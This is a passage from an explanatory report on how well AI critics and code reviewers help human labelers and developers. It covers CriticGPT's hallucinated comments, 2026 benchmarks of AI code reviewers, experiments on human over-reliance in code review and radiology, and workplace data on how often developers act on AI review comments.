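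Longer critiques were more comprehensive but had more hallucinated problems and nitpicks. On a graph of comprehensiveness against the avoidance of false and trivial problems, the critic's four settings form a trade-off curve. McAleese and colleagues plotted teams on the same graph, using the natural bugs, and the teams lay beyond the curve, combining the two qualities better than the critic did alone.

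As a made-up example, suppose 50% of the critic's short critiques are comprehensive and 30% contain a bad comment, while 70% of its long critiques are comprehensive and 60% contain a bad comment. At a setting halfway between them, 60% would be comprehensive and 45% would contain a bad comment. If 60% of a team's critiques are comprehensive and 35% contain a bad comment, the team lies beyond the curve, because no setting of the critic does as well on both measures. But the critic's short critiques still contain bad comments less often than the team's, and its long ones are still comprehensive more often.

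So labelers were better at choosing which comments to leave out than random deletion or the reward model. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the labelers added something, but the comparison depends on this critic and this search. With more samples or a better reward model, the curve could move past the teams.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did not test which point on the curve produces the best training data. They would have had to collect labels at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models, which they judged too expensive.

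### Graders from the same pool

The count of hallucinated problems depends on graders noticing them. The graders came from the same pool as the labelers who wrote the critiques, with similar experience and probably similar gaps in their knowledge. A false claim that convinced a labeler in a team may have convinced the grader too.

This could make teams look better than they were. Suppose the critic makes 40 false claims, of which 20 are obviously false and 20 would convince most labelers. The teams delete the obvious ones and keep the rest. The graders also recognize only the obvious ones, so they count 20 false claims from the critic and none from the teams, even though the teams kept 20.

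Graders can also make the opposite mistake and mark a true comment about an unfamiliar library as a fake problem. If labelers in teams deleted such comments because they didn't know the library either, the teams would get credit for removing an error when they had removed a useful warning.

Graders agreed with each other most on whether a critique had caught the reference bug. They agreed clearly less on whether a critique was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or contained a hallucinated problem, which are the questions the team results depend on. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. This disagreement was worst on badly rated answers from ordinary ChatGPT data, for which they had no description of a reference bug. They agreed much more when they had a description of an inserted bug, probably because it gave them something definite to look for.

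Random disagreement among graders doesn't explain the team results, because it would move the preference rates toward 50%. A mistake that most graders share could still explain them, since it would push the scores the same way each time, and higher agreement can't rule it out.

OpenAI acknowledges that labelers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing the critic's hallucinations, but doesn't say how often. Like the summary experiment, the evaluation didn't measure how many hallucinated problems labelers accept when the answer is sound, because it used only code with a known bug. McAleese and colleagues noted that the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was still "quite high" in absolute terms, even after they reduced it.

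### A false comment about encryption

The paper's appendix includes a critique in which at least one comment is a hallucinated bug, according to the caption. The request was for two Python functions, one to encrypt a string with a given key and one to decrypt it. The answer, written by a person for an earlier study, used AES, a standard encryption method, from the PyCryptodome package. CriticGPT made two specific comments on it.

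One of the critic's comments was about the line that loads the package, `from Crypto.Cipher import AES`. The critic claimed that PyCryptodome's "preferred namespace" is `Cryptodome`, and that using `Crypto` risks a clash with PyCrypto, an older and insecure package. But according to PyCryptodome's *Installation* page, the normal version installs itself under the name `Crypto`, so the answer used the right name. A separate version, `pycryptodomex`, is meant for projects that need to keep it apart from the old package. A labeler who took the critic's advice and changed only the name in the code would probably break it, because Python would look for a package that isn't installed.

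The warning does have some basis. The same page tells users not to install PyCrypto and PyCryptodome together, because they interfere with each other. Nothing in the request or the answer suggests that anyone had done that. The comment combines a real risk in unusual circumstances with a false statement about the package, and both sound as if they come from an experienced user. Even a labeler with five years of Python experience would have to read the installation instructions to tell them apart if none of that experience involved encryption.

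The critic's other comment was right. The answer's encryption method produces a tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect changes to the message. The answer threw the tag away and decrypted without checking it, so if someone changed the encrypted message, the decryption function would return the altered text without warning.

CriticGPT missed a simpler bug. The request was to encrypt a string, but PyCryptodome's encryption function accepts bytes, not strings. The answer passes the string without converting it, so encrypting "hello" fails with an error. A labeler who ran the function once would have found this in a minute, but one who spent the time investigating package names might never have run it. The critique would have been more useful if it had covered this bug instead of the package.

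People reading code can also report bugs that aren't there. In the critic's example about files in /safedir, the shortened code that OpenAI published seemed to use an undefined error type, FileAccessError, but the full answer in the appendix defines it at the top. A labeler who saw only the short version and flagged the error type would have reported a hallucinated bug. CriticGPT's additional comments on the full answer were mostly overblown. For example, it criticized the code for opening the file only for reading, though the request didn't mention writing.

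### How often critics were wrong in 2026

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was starting to build similar models into its labeling. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. Newer critics can usually open the rest of a project and run the code, and researchers have tested several on hard-to-spot bugs.

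In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches (changes to existing code) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for websites. All 90 had passed their original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after running stricter tests and checking some by hand. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering, and gave a pass or fail verdict.

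| Model | Wrong patches passed, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches failed, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even the best setting passed 45% of the wrong patches, and the worst passed 78%. The settings also failed between 6% and 20% of correct patches. The rates for wrong patches probably overstate the models' errors, because the stricter tests are based on the official fix and may require things that the original bug report didn't ask for. When Shen and colleagues had a Claude model check this, it judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches, and did not require it for 32. Of those 6, Opus passed one at medium effort and one at high effort. Six patches are too few for a reliable error rate,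 and no person redid the sorting.

The text of the reviews was often better than the verdict. Of the 290 reviews that passed a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong but did not treat it as a reason to reject the patch. A labeler who reads the comments could use this information, which is missing from the verdict alone.

The false alarms also differed from CriticGPT's. Of the 27 times a model rejected a correct patch, 18 were for a real flaw that the official fix also has, and 5 were for a real flaw outside the scope of the bug report. Only one was for a defect that doesn't occur. In 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, the model gave either a specific input and its result or a command it had run and the output, so a labeler could check the claim by repeating the test. Language models did all this sorting too, and Shen and colleagues warn that no person validated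 it.

Models that can't run code make more unfounded claims. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five older models whether short programs, some correct and some with known bugs, met their written requirements. In one collection, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to suggest a fix as well. Across these three tasks, the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2% to zero. A critic always has to write an explanation, so these figures suggest that asking for a critique can itself produce false criticism, at least in models of that generation.

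Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that the five models gave for 4,190 wrongful rejections. Of these, 48% were claims of a mistake in the program's logic, often with no example of an input that would make it fail. Another 14% were claims that the program broke a requirement that the model had made up. Complaints about style were comparatively rare. A labeler can usually dismiss a complaint about style at a glance, but has to work through the program to disprove a vague claim about its logic.

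Two other benchmarks measured how many known bugs critics find in real projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 bugs that developers had found and fixed in open-source projects, and gave each critic the change that had introduced the bug. The best critic, which used Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, from five months earlier. Critics did considerably worse on code from one large company's private projects, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

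Part of that improvement came from listing more problems. Opus 5 listed about six per change, and Opus 4.6 about two. When Yang and colleagues counted only the first comment, Opus 5 found about 42% of the bugs and Opus 4.6 about 36%. The benchmark counts bugs found and doesn't penalize false comments, so it can't show how much the longer lists reduced accuracy.

Results also vary a lot with the choice of bugs and the scoring method. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested critics on 584 code changes with known defects. The strongest critics found only about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

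Yang and colleagues also estimated that people and the best critic would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in their study, counting a bug as caught if either the original human reviewers or the critic had found it. This assumes that people given the critic's list would delete none of its correct comments and would search as hard as they would without it.

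## Where reviewers look once they have an AI review

One controlled experiment with professional developers suggests that people search code less when they have an AI review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, hid issues in short programs and asked 29 developers to review them. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review found no more of the hidden issues than those who started without a review, even though the ChatGPT reviews already listed many of them.

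### How the experiment worked

The researchers used six small programs, including a stopwatch, a maze generator and a to-do list, each in Java and in Python. The 12 versions were 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers inserted 48 issues, between one and seven per version, and avoided bugs that anyone would notice at once, such as those that crash the program. About 70% of the issues were problems with structure or documentation, such as duplicated code, and the rest made the program work incorrectly.

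The developers had a median of ten years' programming experience. The plan was for each to review three programs, one under each of these conditions:

- No AI review.
- A review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. The researchers simply asked it for a detailed review of the program.
- A perfect review, which listed exactly the inserted issues. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatic.

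The comments appeared in the code editor, where developers could edit, delete or add to them. As in OpenAI's pre-filled forms, a comment that the developer ignored stayed in the review. Software in the editor logged actions such as opening and switching between files, and the researchers used these logs to time the work. Not everyone finished, so they analysed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

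### What developers kept and what they added

| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues listed at the start (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of inserted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
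| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average, but the average number kept, 7.1, is only 81% of the average number listed, 8.8. The figures probably differ because the 89% is an average of each developer's percentage. If one developer keeps all 3 issues on a short list and another keeps 7 of 14, their percentages average 75%, but together they keep 10 of 17, or 59%. ChatGPT's lists ranged from 0 to 14 issues, so developers probably deleted a larger share of the long ones. The researchers didn't report how many comments were false, so neither figure shows how many were right.

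Subtracting the issues developers kept from the AI review from their final total gives the number they added themselves. Unaided developers wrote down 7.7 issues each, and those with the ChatGPT review added 4.7. As in the summary experiment, some of this drop is harmless. Developers with the perfect review added 5.6 issues, none of which were inserted issues. Unaided developers found about two inserted issues each, so they reported between five and six others. That is about as many as developers with the perfect review added, which suggests that those developers had not stopped looking.

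The extra issues in the reviews that started from ChatGPT were mostly minor. Two outside developers, who agreed only modestly with each other, rated issues from 1 (no need to fix before approving the code) to 3 (must be fixed). The inserted issues averaged 2.2, further issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's further issues averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments praised a method's logic and said it "might benefit from comments". But ChatGPT missed a bug in a number-conversion program that used base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16). The program would convert 255 to 377 instead of FF, so a developer who tried the hexadecimal option once would probably have noticed.

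The researchers' main evidence that an AI review narrows the search is the number of different lines that developers commented on. Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371 different lines in total, 23% fewer than the 484 for unaided developers. But individual developers commented on about the same number of lines in every condition. The total fell because different developers commented on the same lines. The experiment's design partly caused this overlap, since everyone who had ChatGPT's help with a program got the same review. Two people who keep the same eight comments will overlap on those lines however hard they search elsewhere. The count also leaves out lines that a developer read and found nothing wrong with.

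An AI review therefore makes a second person's review less useful, whatever the reason for the overlap. In one program, three unaided developers reported eight issues in places where only one of them commented, while three developers with the ChatGPT review reported three such issues.

The AI reviews didn't save time either. The median times in the table were longer with them, but the differences could be chance, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as errors. Developers with the perfect review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for unaided developers. Developers who searched the code less probably used that time to check the comments. Developers' confidence didn't change measurably, so those who had overlooked half of the inserted issues were about as sure of their reviews with ChatGPT's help as without it.

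### How many issues could they have found?

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the inserted issues on average. Suppose developers had kept all of these and then searched for the remaining 58% as well as unaided developers, who found half of the issues. The final reviews would have contained

$$42\% + 0.5 \times 58\% = 71\%$$

Developers who had ChatGPT's review found 50% of the inserted issues. ChatGPT had listed 42%, so if the developers kept all of these, they found only 8 of every 58 issues it had missed, or 14%, rather than the expected half. Similarly, OpenAI's labelers who started from CriticGPT's drafts wrote critiques no more comprehensive than the drafts.

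The 71% is a rough estimate because it combines a mean (42%) with a median (50%), and the two can differ noticeably with so few issues per program. The estimate would change only slightly, to 68% if unaided developers found 45% on average or 74% if they found 55%. But the 50% for developers with the ChatGPT review is also a median, and their mean could be higher.

Tufano and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a developer found each inserted issue. The model doesn't rely on medians, and it also shows no effect of the ChatGPT review. Its standard error implies that if unaided developers find an issue half the time, developers with ChatGPT's help could find it anywhere from about 33% to 66% of the time. The 71% is just outside that range, but the real range is probably wider because the model treats findings by the same developer as unrelated. The researchers warn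 that with 24 reviews per condition, their study may be too small to give reliable results.

The bigger problem is that the issues ChatGPT missed may also be harder for people to find. Suppose there are 100 issues and ChatGPT finds the 42 easiest. Unaided developers find 50, made up of 35 of those 42 and 15 of the other 58. Developers who kept ChatGPT's 42 and searched the rest as hard as before would then find 57, so the loss from searching less would be 7 issues rather than 21. If unaided developers found all 42 of ChatGPT's issues plus 8 others, the expected total would be 50, and there would be no loss.

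Human reviewers don't report everything that an AI model finds. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had a GPT-4 model review 179 code changes that people had already reviewed in open-source projects. The model made 1,290 comments, and 1,189 of them matched nothing the human reviewers had written. The researchers checked 292 of these and judged about 40% to be meaningful. Some human reviewers may have noticed a problem and decided not to mention it.

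But people and models seem to find the same bugs hard. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best critic caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before the change went into the project, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. So 71% is probably too high, and the true loss from searching less is between 0 and 21 points.

### Accepting false comments and overlooking what the AI missed

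A reviewer with an AI review can mistakenly accept a false comment or stop searching in places where the AI made no comment. Someone who carefully checks every comment will avoid the first mistake but can still make the second, and may be more likely to, because checking leaves less time to search.

Tufano and colleagues studied the code that reviewers leave unsearched, but most later experiments on code review have measured whether people accept what the AI tells them. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the revision as written by a person or by an AI made no measurable difference.

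Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people to accept or reject real code changes after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the AI also gave its review comments, participants followed the recommendation 89% of the time, more often than when they saw the recommendation alone. With further explanations next to the code, they trusted the AI most but followed it less often. The rate measures how often people agreed with the AI, so it doesn't capture flaws that neither mentioned.

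Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing code without an AI review. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled parts of it as AI-generated. Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label, by up to 60% for more complex code, and scanned it about as thoroughly as without the label. A label alone can evidently draw attention to part of a program, but the study didn't test whether reviewers then neglected the rest or missed more bugs.

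Neither of these studies repeats the 2024 experiment with newer critics, longer programs or a record of what reviewers read. Crupi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both cited that experiment as evidence when they warned in 2026 that AI reviews redirect attention. According to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar who tried two versions of an AI review tool generally preferred to have the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues instead recommend giving the AI's review only after the person has finished reviewing.

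### Eye tracking in radiology

Radiology has the closest tests of whether people search less where an AI marks nothing. In these tests, a program marks suspicious areas on an image. A mark is simpler than a written comment, but both direct the reader to one place and leave the rest unmarked.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten experienced mammogram readers as they read 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median detection rate on these fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they fixed their gaze on a point in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

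The readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without the AI. So with the AI they missed more cancers but did not accept more false marks. They may have become more reluctant to call any image suspicious, which would explain both changes. Every reader also saw the cases without AI first, so the second reading could account for part of the change.

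Reviewers can look at less of an image and still be more accurate overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the AI's marks, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the cancer itself instead of 4.4. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they took about as long as they did without the AI. The published averages don't include separate results for cancers that the AI missed.

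Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite change in a small study of chest X-rays. Three radiologists looked at images with boxes that imitated an AI's marks, and later at the same images without the boxes. With the boxes, they took about five seconds longer and looked at more of the lungs. But the researchers analysed eye movements only on images where the box was in the right place.

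The radiology study reported accuracy for the 12 images that contained a nodule but no boxes. Two radiologists found slightly more of these nodules in the session with boxes than in the session without them (8 versus 7, and 7 versus 5). The third found only 2 with boxes, compared with 8 without. This radiologist was also the fastest of the three and agreed with the boxes, or with their absence, on about 95% of all the images. Twelve images and three radiologists are too few to prove much, but averages like those from the code experiment could hide similar differences between reviewers.

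### When a more reliable AI makes people search less

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested how the reliability of marks affects searching. They asked 163 people to look for a T among L-shaped figures on a noisy background. When an image contained a T, one group saw a red circle around the T 75% of the time and around a wrong figure 25% of the time. The rates were reversed for a second group, and a third group saw no circles.

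People without circles found the T 63% of the time. People with reliable circles found it 89% of the time when the circle was around it and 42% of the time when the circle was around something else. They found 78% overall, so the reliable circles helped even though people missed more of the Ts outside them. People with unreliable circles found 62% of the Ts outside the circles, about the same as people without circles.

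Every image with a T in this experiment also had a circle somewhere, so the results don't cover what people do when an AI marks nothing. But they suggest that people search less outside the marks when the marks are usually right. If reviewers treat AI comments the same way, better critics will raise the total number of bugs found but make people less likely to find the bugs the critic misses. This effect would matter more for critics like the best one Yang and colleagues tested, which finds most known bugs, than for the ChatGPT of 2024. The bugs that today's critics miss are more often in large changes or require understanding other parts of the project, so finding them depends on the kind of searching that reviewers might give up.

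## How developers and scientists treat AI review comments in daily work

Participants in the code experiments did not have to fix the code. In daily work, an AI reviewer comments on a change to a real project, and the developer who wrote the change usually decides whether to act on the comments. Records from companies and open-source projects show that developers leave many of these comments unaddressed, though the number depends on what researchers count as acting on a comment.

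### How many comments developers act on

Researchers sometimes cite a figure of 60% to 70% of AI review comments going unresolved. It comes from *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (2025), in which Goldman, Lin and colleagues studied 4,000 comments that an AI reviewer made at the software company Atlassian in June and July 2025. They counted a comment as resolved if a later code change altered the exact line it pointed to. Developers resolved 43% of comments about readability, 42% about bugs, 36% about maintainability and 29% about design, so "60% to 70%" is a rounded range of the unresolved shares. The first three types made up 3,639 of the comments, and developers resolved 40% of them. These results come from one company and one tool, which ran on a model from 2024.

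*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year of using an AI review tool at Atlassian. In the latest week measured, in July 2025, developers resolved 38.7% of the tool's comments and 44.5% of those by human reviewers. It is unlikely that more than half of the human comments were wrong, so an unresolved comment is not necessarily a wrong one.

Before the tool posts a comment, a filter estimates whether a developer will act on it. Atlassian trained the filter on over 50,000 earlier comments, each labeled by whether a developer had resolved it. A correct comment that calls for a week of restructuring will probably be labeled "unresolved", and the filter will learn to hold back similar comments.

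*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), Google's paper on its own AI reviewer, estimates that developers resolved about 40% of the tool's comments. They clicked a feedback button on only about 10%, so they often followed a comment without giving feedback.

The largest of these studies, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), found much higher rates. It covered 54,713 comments that three AI agents left on 341 Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The researchers counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion thread as resolved.

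| Comments by | What counted as resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI reviewer | A later change to the code (estimate) | about 40% |
| Atlassian's AI reviewer | A change to the line in question | 38.7% |
| Atlassian's human reviewers | A change to the line in question | 44.5% |
| Copilot, on GitHub | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor, on GitHub | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 67.2% |
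| Codex, on GitHub | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8% |

A developer on GitHub can mark a thread as resolved just to clear it away, without changing anything, so the GitHub figures don't show that open-source developers trust AI more than Atlassian's engineers do.

### Unresolved comments that were right

Cynthia and colleagues also looked at why comments stayed unresolved. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments in their data, 93% had no reply. They read 470 discussions in which the code's author had replied, and sorted them by what the author said.

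In 114 of the 470 discussions, the developer had accepted the comment and often already made the change, but nobody had marked the thread as resolved. In 112, the developer said the code was that way on purpose. For example, one agent objected that an alert didn't disappear immediately, and the developer replied that this was intended. Only 67 replies called the comment incorrect and another 12 pointed out that the code already dealt with the problem, which together make up 17% of the discussions. In the rest, developers mostly disputed the comment, put the work off, handed it to someone else, accepted the flaw as a trade-off or left the question open.

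These verdicts come from the developers themselves and cover only the comments they answered. Developers can also be wrong. One reply in Atlassian's feedback records reads, "Nope we were wrong, the AI was right!"

A comment can also count as resolved when the problem is still there. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a function accepts a quantity of −3 when it should accept only positive numbers. The next change only reformats the line, but a program that checks for changed lines now counts the comment as resolved. A second change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third fixes the problem, and a fourth brings it back by altering another function. Alenezi tested such a program on made-up code histories. In the versions where the problem remained, it wrongly reported a fix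 73% of the time. The error rate may be lower in real projects.

Even a wrong comment can lead to a useful change. An Atlassian engineer wrote about one: "Good suggestion. Incorrect. But highlighted something worth commenting in the code itself."

### How many comments were false

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a program for detecting hallucinated review comments. The researchers had Atlassian's AI reviewer comment on 97 finished code changes from 14 of the company's projects. The reviewer used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. Two researchers checked each of the 143 comments against the code, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 32 comments, or 22%, to be hallucinated.

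In the paper's example, the only change to the code is that the program no longer waits while it fetches a user's record. The comment warns of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, but the change doesn't touch any query. The warning sounds like one a careful reviewer would give, and a reader has to look at the code to see that it doesn't apply.

The 22% figure depends on a strict definition of hallucination. The researchers counted a whole comment as hallucinated if it contained one unsupported claim, and they checked claims only against the changed code, so a true remark about another file could count as unsupported.

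Developers' reactions were a poor guide to which comments the code supported. Over three months, developers gave a thumbs-up to 370 (66%) of the 557 comments they rated. Among comments the detector judged to be supported, at most 72% got a thumbs-up. The detector had agreed fairly well with the researchers, so the small difference suggests that developers dislike many supported comments, perhaps because they are trivial, or like some unsupported ones.

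### What reviewers complain about

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they invited answered, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

About 1,200 developers described how they respond to AI comments on code they review. Of these, 89% said they checked whether comments were valid or relevant, 56% said they dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and 4% said they mostly ignored the comments. These are percentages of developers, not of comments.

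False comments were not the most common complaint. Respondents said how often they ran into each problem, and these are the shares who did so at least half the time:

- The AI missed important issues: 54%.
- Its comments were too long or complex: 53%.
- They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on the AI: 46%.
- It made nitpicks: 42%.
- Its comments were inaccurate: 35%.
- Its comments were hard or slow to verify: 28%.

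Still, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. Both figures are self-reported. One interviewee said some AI comments look plausible but make no sense, so "people go ahead and change the code" and introduce new problems. Having to change the code, then, doesn't always stop people from accepting a false comment.

Reviewers also use AI to draft their own comments, which is closer to what a labeler does with a pre-filled critique. Of 996 people who answered a question about this, 46% chose which of the AI's comments to post, 39% edited them first, and 23% had the AI post them automatically, without changes. People could give more than one answer, so some presumably edit comments on one project and let the AI post automatically on another.

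### Scientists who judged AI reviews of papers

Developers rarely write down whether a review comment is true. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) describes a study in which experts did this for reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had made the original human reviews public. The researchers had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same early manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files and any code. They split the human and AI reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists judged the ones on papers in their own subfields. This took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per judgement.

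The scientists rated 86% of GPT-5.2's points correct, 84% of Claude's and 82% of Gemini's. They rated 92% of points correct from the human reviewer they considered the best on each paper, and 79% from the one they considered the worst. Correct AI points tended to matter more than correct points from the best human. About a quarter of the AI points matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct, so the fact that human reviewers didn't mention a problem is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

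Not all of the remaining 14% to 18% of AI points were false. Raters were told to mark a point "Not Correct" at "any slight doubt", including when the point wasn't clearly stated. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a fact-checking study that reused these ratings, found that many of the points marked incorrect were errors of judgement, not of fact.

The form also had no option for "I couldn't check this". Unlike OpenAI's graders, these scientists had to mark each point correct or incorrect, and could explain any difficulty only in an optional comment. The percentages may therefore include points that merely seemed right, along with those an expert had confirmed. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found that they didn't clearly match. The scientist who judged this point was impressed and said that reviewing code regularly would take too much time, though verifying such a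 point also takes some of that time.

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same points. The two scientists agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because scientists called most points correct. The overall error rate may be about right even though experts often disagree about which points are wrong.

Some errors were easy to settle. Claude criticized a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, and the scientist replied with the line numbers where the paper corrects it. Recognizing other errors required knowledge of the field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but the scientist explained that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such details internal and aren't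 expected to publish them. The weakness that scientists mentioned most often in their comments was that the AI reviews missed a field's norms. A labeler from outside the field could confirm GPT-5.2's claim against the paper and still not know that the missing detail was no reason to mark the paper down.

### Why developers act on fewer comments than reviewers keep

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers kept an average of 89% of the issues the AI raised, while Atlassian's developers acted on 39% of AI comments. Effort could explain the difference. Keeping a comment in the experiment took no effort because it was already in the review, whereas acting on a comment at work means changing the code, testing it and perhaps waiting for another review.

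Two findings fit this hypothesis. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, developers accepted 75.5% of comments that came with a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those without one. At Atlassian, developers were least likely to act on comments about design, which often require the largest changes. But the first finding may arise because agents offer code changes mainly for simple problems, where they are more often right. The comment features that Cynthia and colleagues measured, including whether a comment came with a code change, predicted developers' responses only slightly better than chance.

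If developers are selective because acting on a comment takes effort, their selectiveness may not carry over to labeling. Labelers, like the people in the experiment, never have to fix the answer they criticize, so keeping a false comment makes no extra work for them.

The two percentages also measure different things, which accounts for some of the gap. A reviewer who agrees with a comment keeps it, but a developer who agrees may still put off the fix or decide it isn't worth making.

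The quality of the comments may differ too. But if 22% of Atlassian's AI comments are hallucinated and developers reject all of them, hallucinations explain only a little over a third of the 61% that developers don't act on. This estimate is rough because the 22% comes from newer models than the 61%. Poor AI comments also can't explain why developers leave 56% of their colleagues' comments unresolved.

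Accountability is another possible reason. Unlike a participant in an experiment, a developer who follows bad advice may have to answer for the broken program. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees avoided running an AI review on a colleague's code because the interviewee would then be responsible for verifying every comment. When a bot posted the comments automatically, the interviewee saw the checking as someone else's job.

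Developers also know their own code, whereas those in the experiment reviewed programs they hadn't written. Cynthia and colleagues found that core developers, the most active fifth on each project, defended the code as a deliberate choice in 29% of their replies to unresolved comments, compared with 17% for other developers. Core developers could reject a comment because they had information about the project that the agent lacked.

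To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same comments on the same code to people who have to make the fixes and to people who don't. None of these studies did so. In 23 of the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer told an AI agent to deal with the comment. If developers are selective because fixing takes effort, future records should show them accepting more comments, including more of the false ones, as agents take over the fixing.

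## What raters do when the AI assistant is wrong

The OpenAI experiments and the workplace records can't show how much labelers over-rely on AI, because each lacks either known AI errors or unaided judgements of the same items. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had both in fact-checking experiments published in October 2025. Labelers who saw the AI assistant's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided labelers when the assistant was right and much worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only its search results and quotations also did better than unaided labelers when the assistant was right, but no worse when it was wrong.

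### Checking sentences from Gemini

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct. They then hired labelers through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, to rate the same sentences. These labelers could search the web but had no special skill in fact-checking.

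The assistant was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. In the paper's example, it quotes one page saying that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and another listing 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. It concludes that strawberries are a good source and gives the verdict "Accurate".

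This output resembles a critique because it makes claims that a labeler can check or accept without checking. But a critic only lists problems, while this assistant judges every sentence and often approves it. It can therefore approve a false sentence or reject a true one, much as a critic can hallucinate a problem in correct code.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI alone rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Labelers without AI help averaged 75.1%, and the majority vote of the five or so people who rated each sentence was correct 80.6% of the time. People could improve on the AI only where it was weak, so the researchers needed a way to find those sentences.

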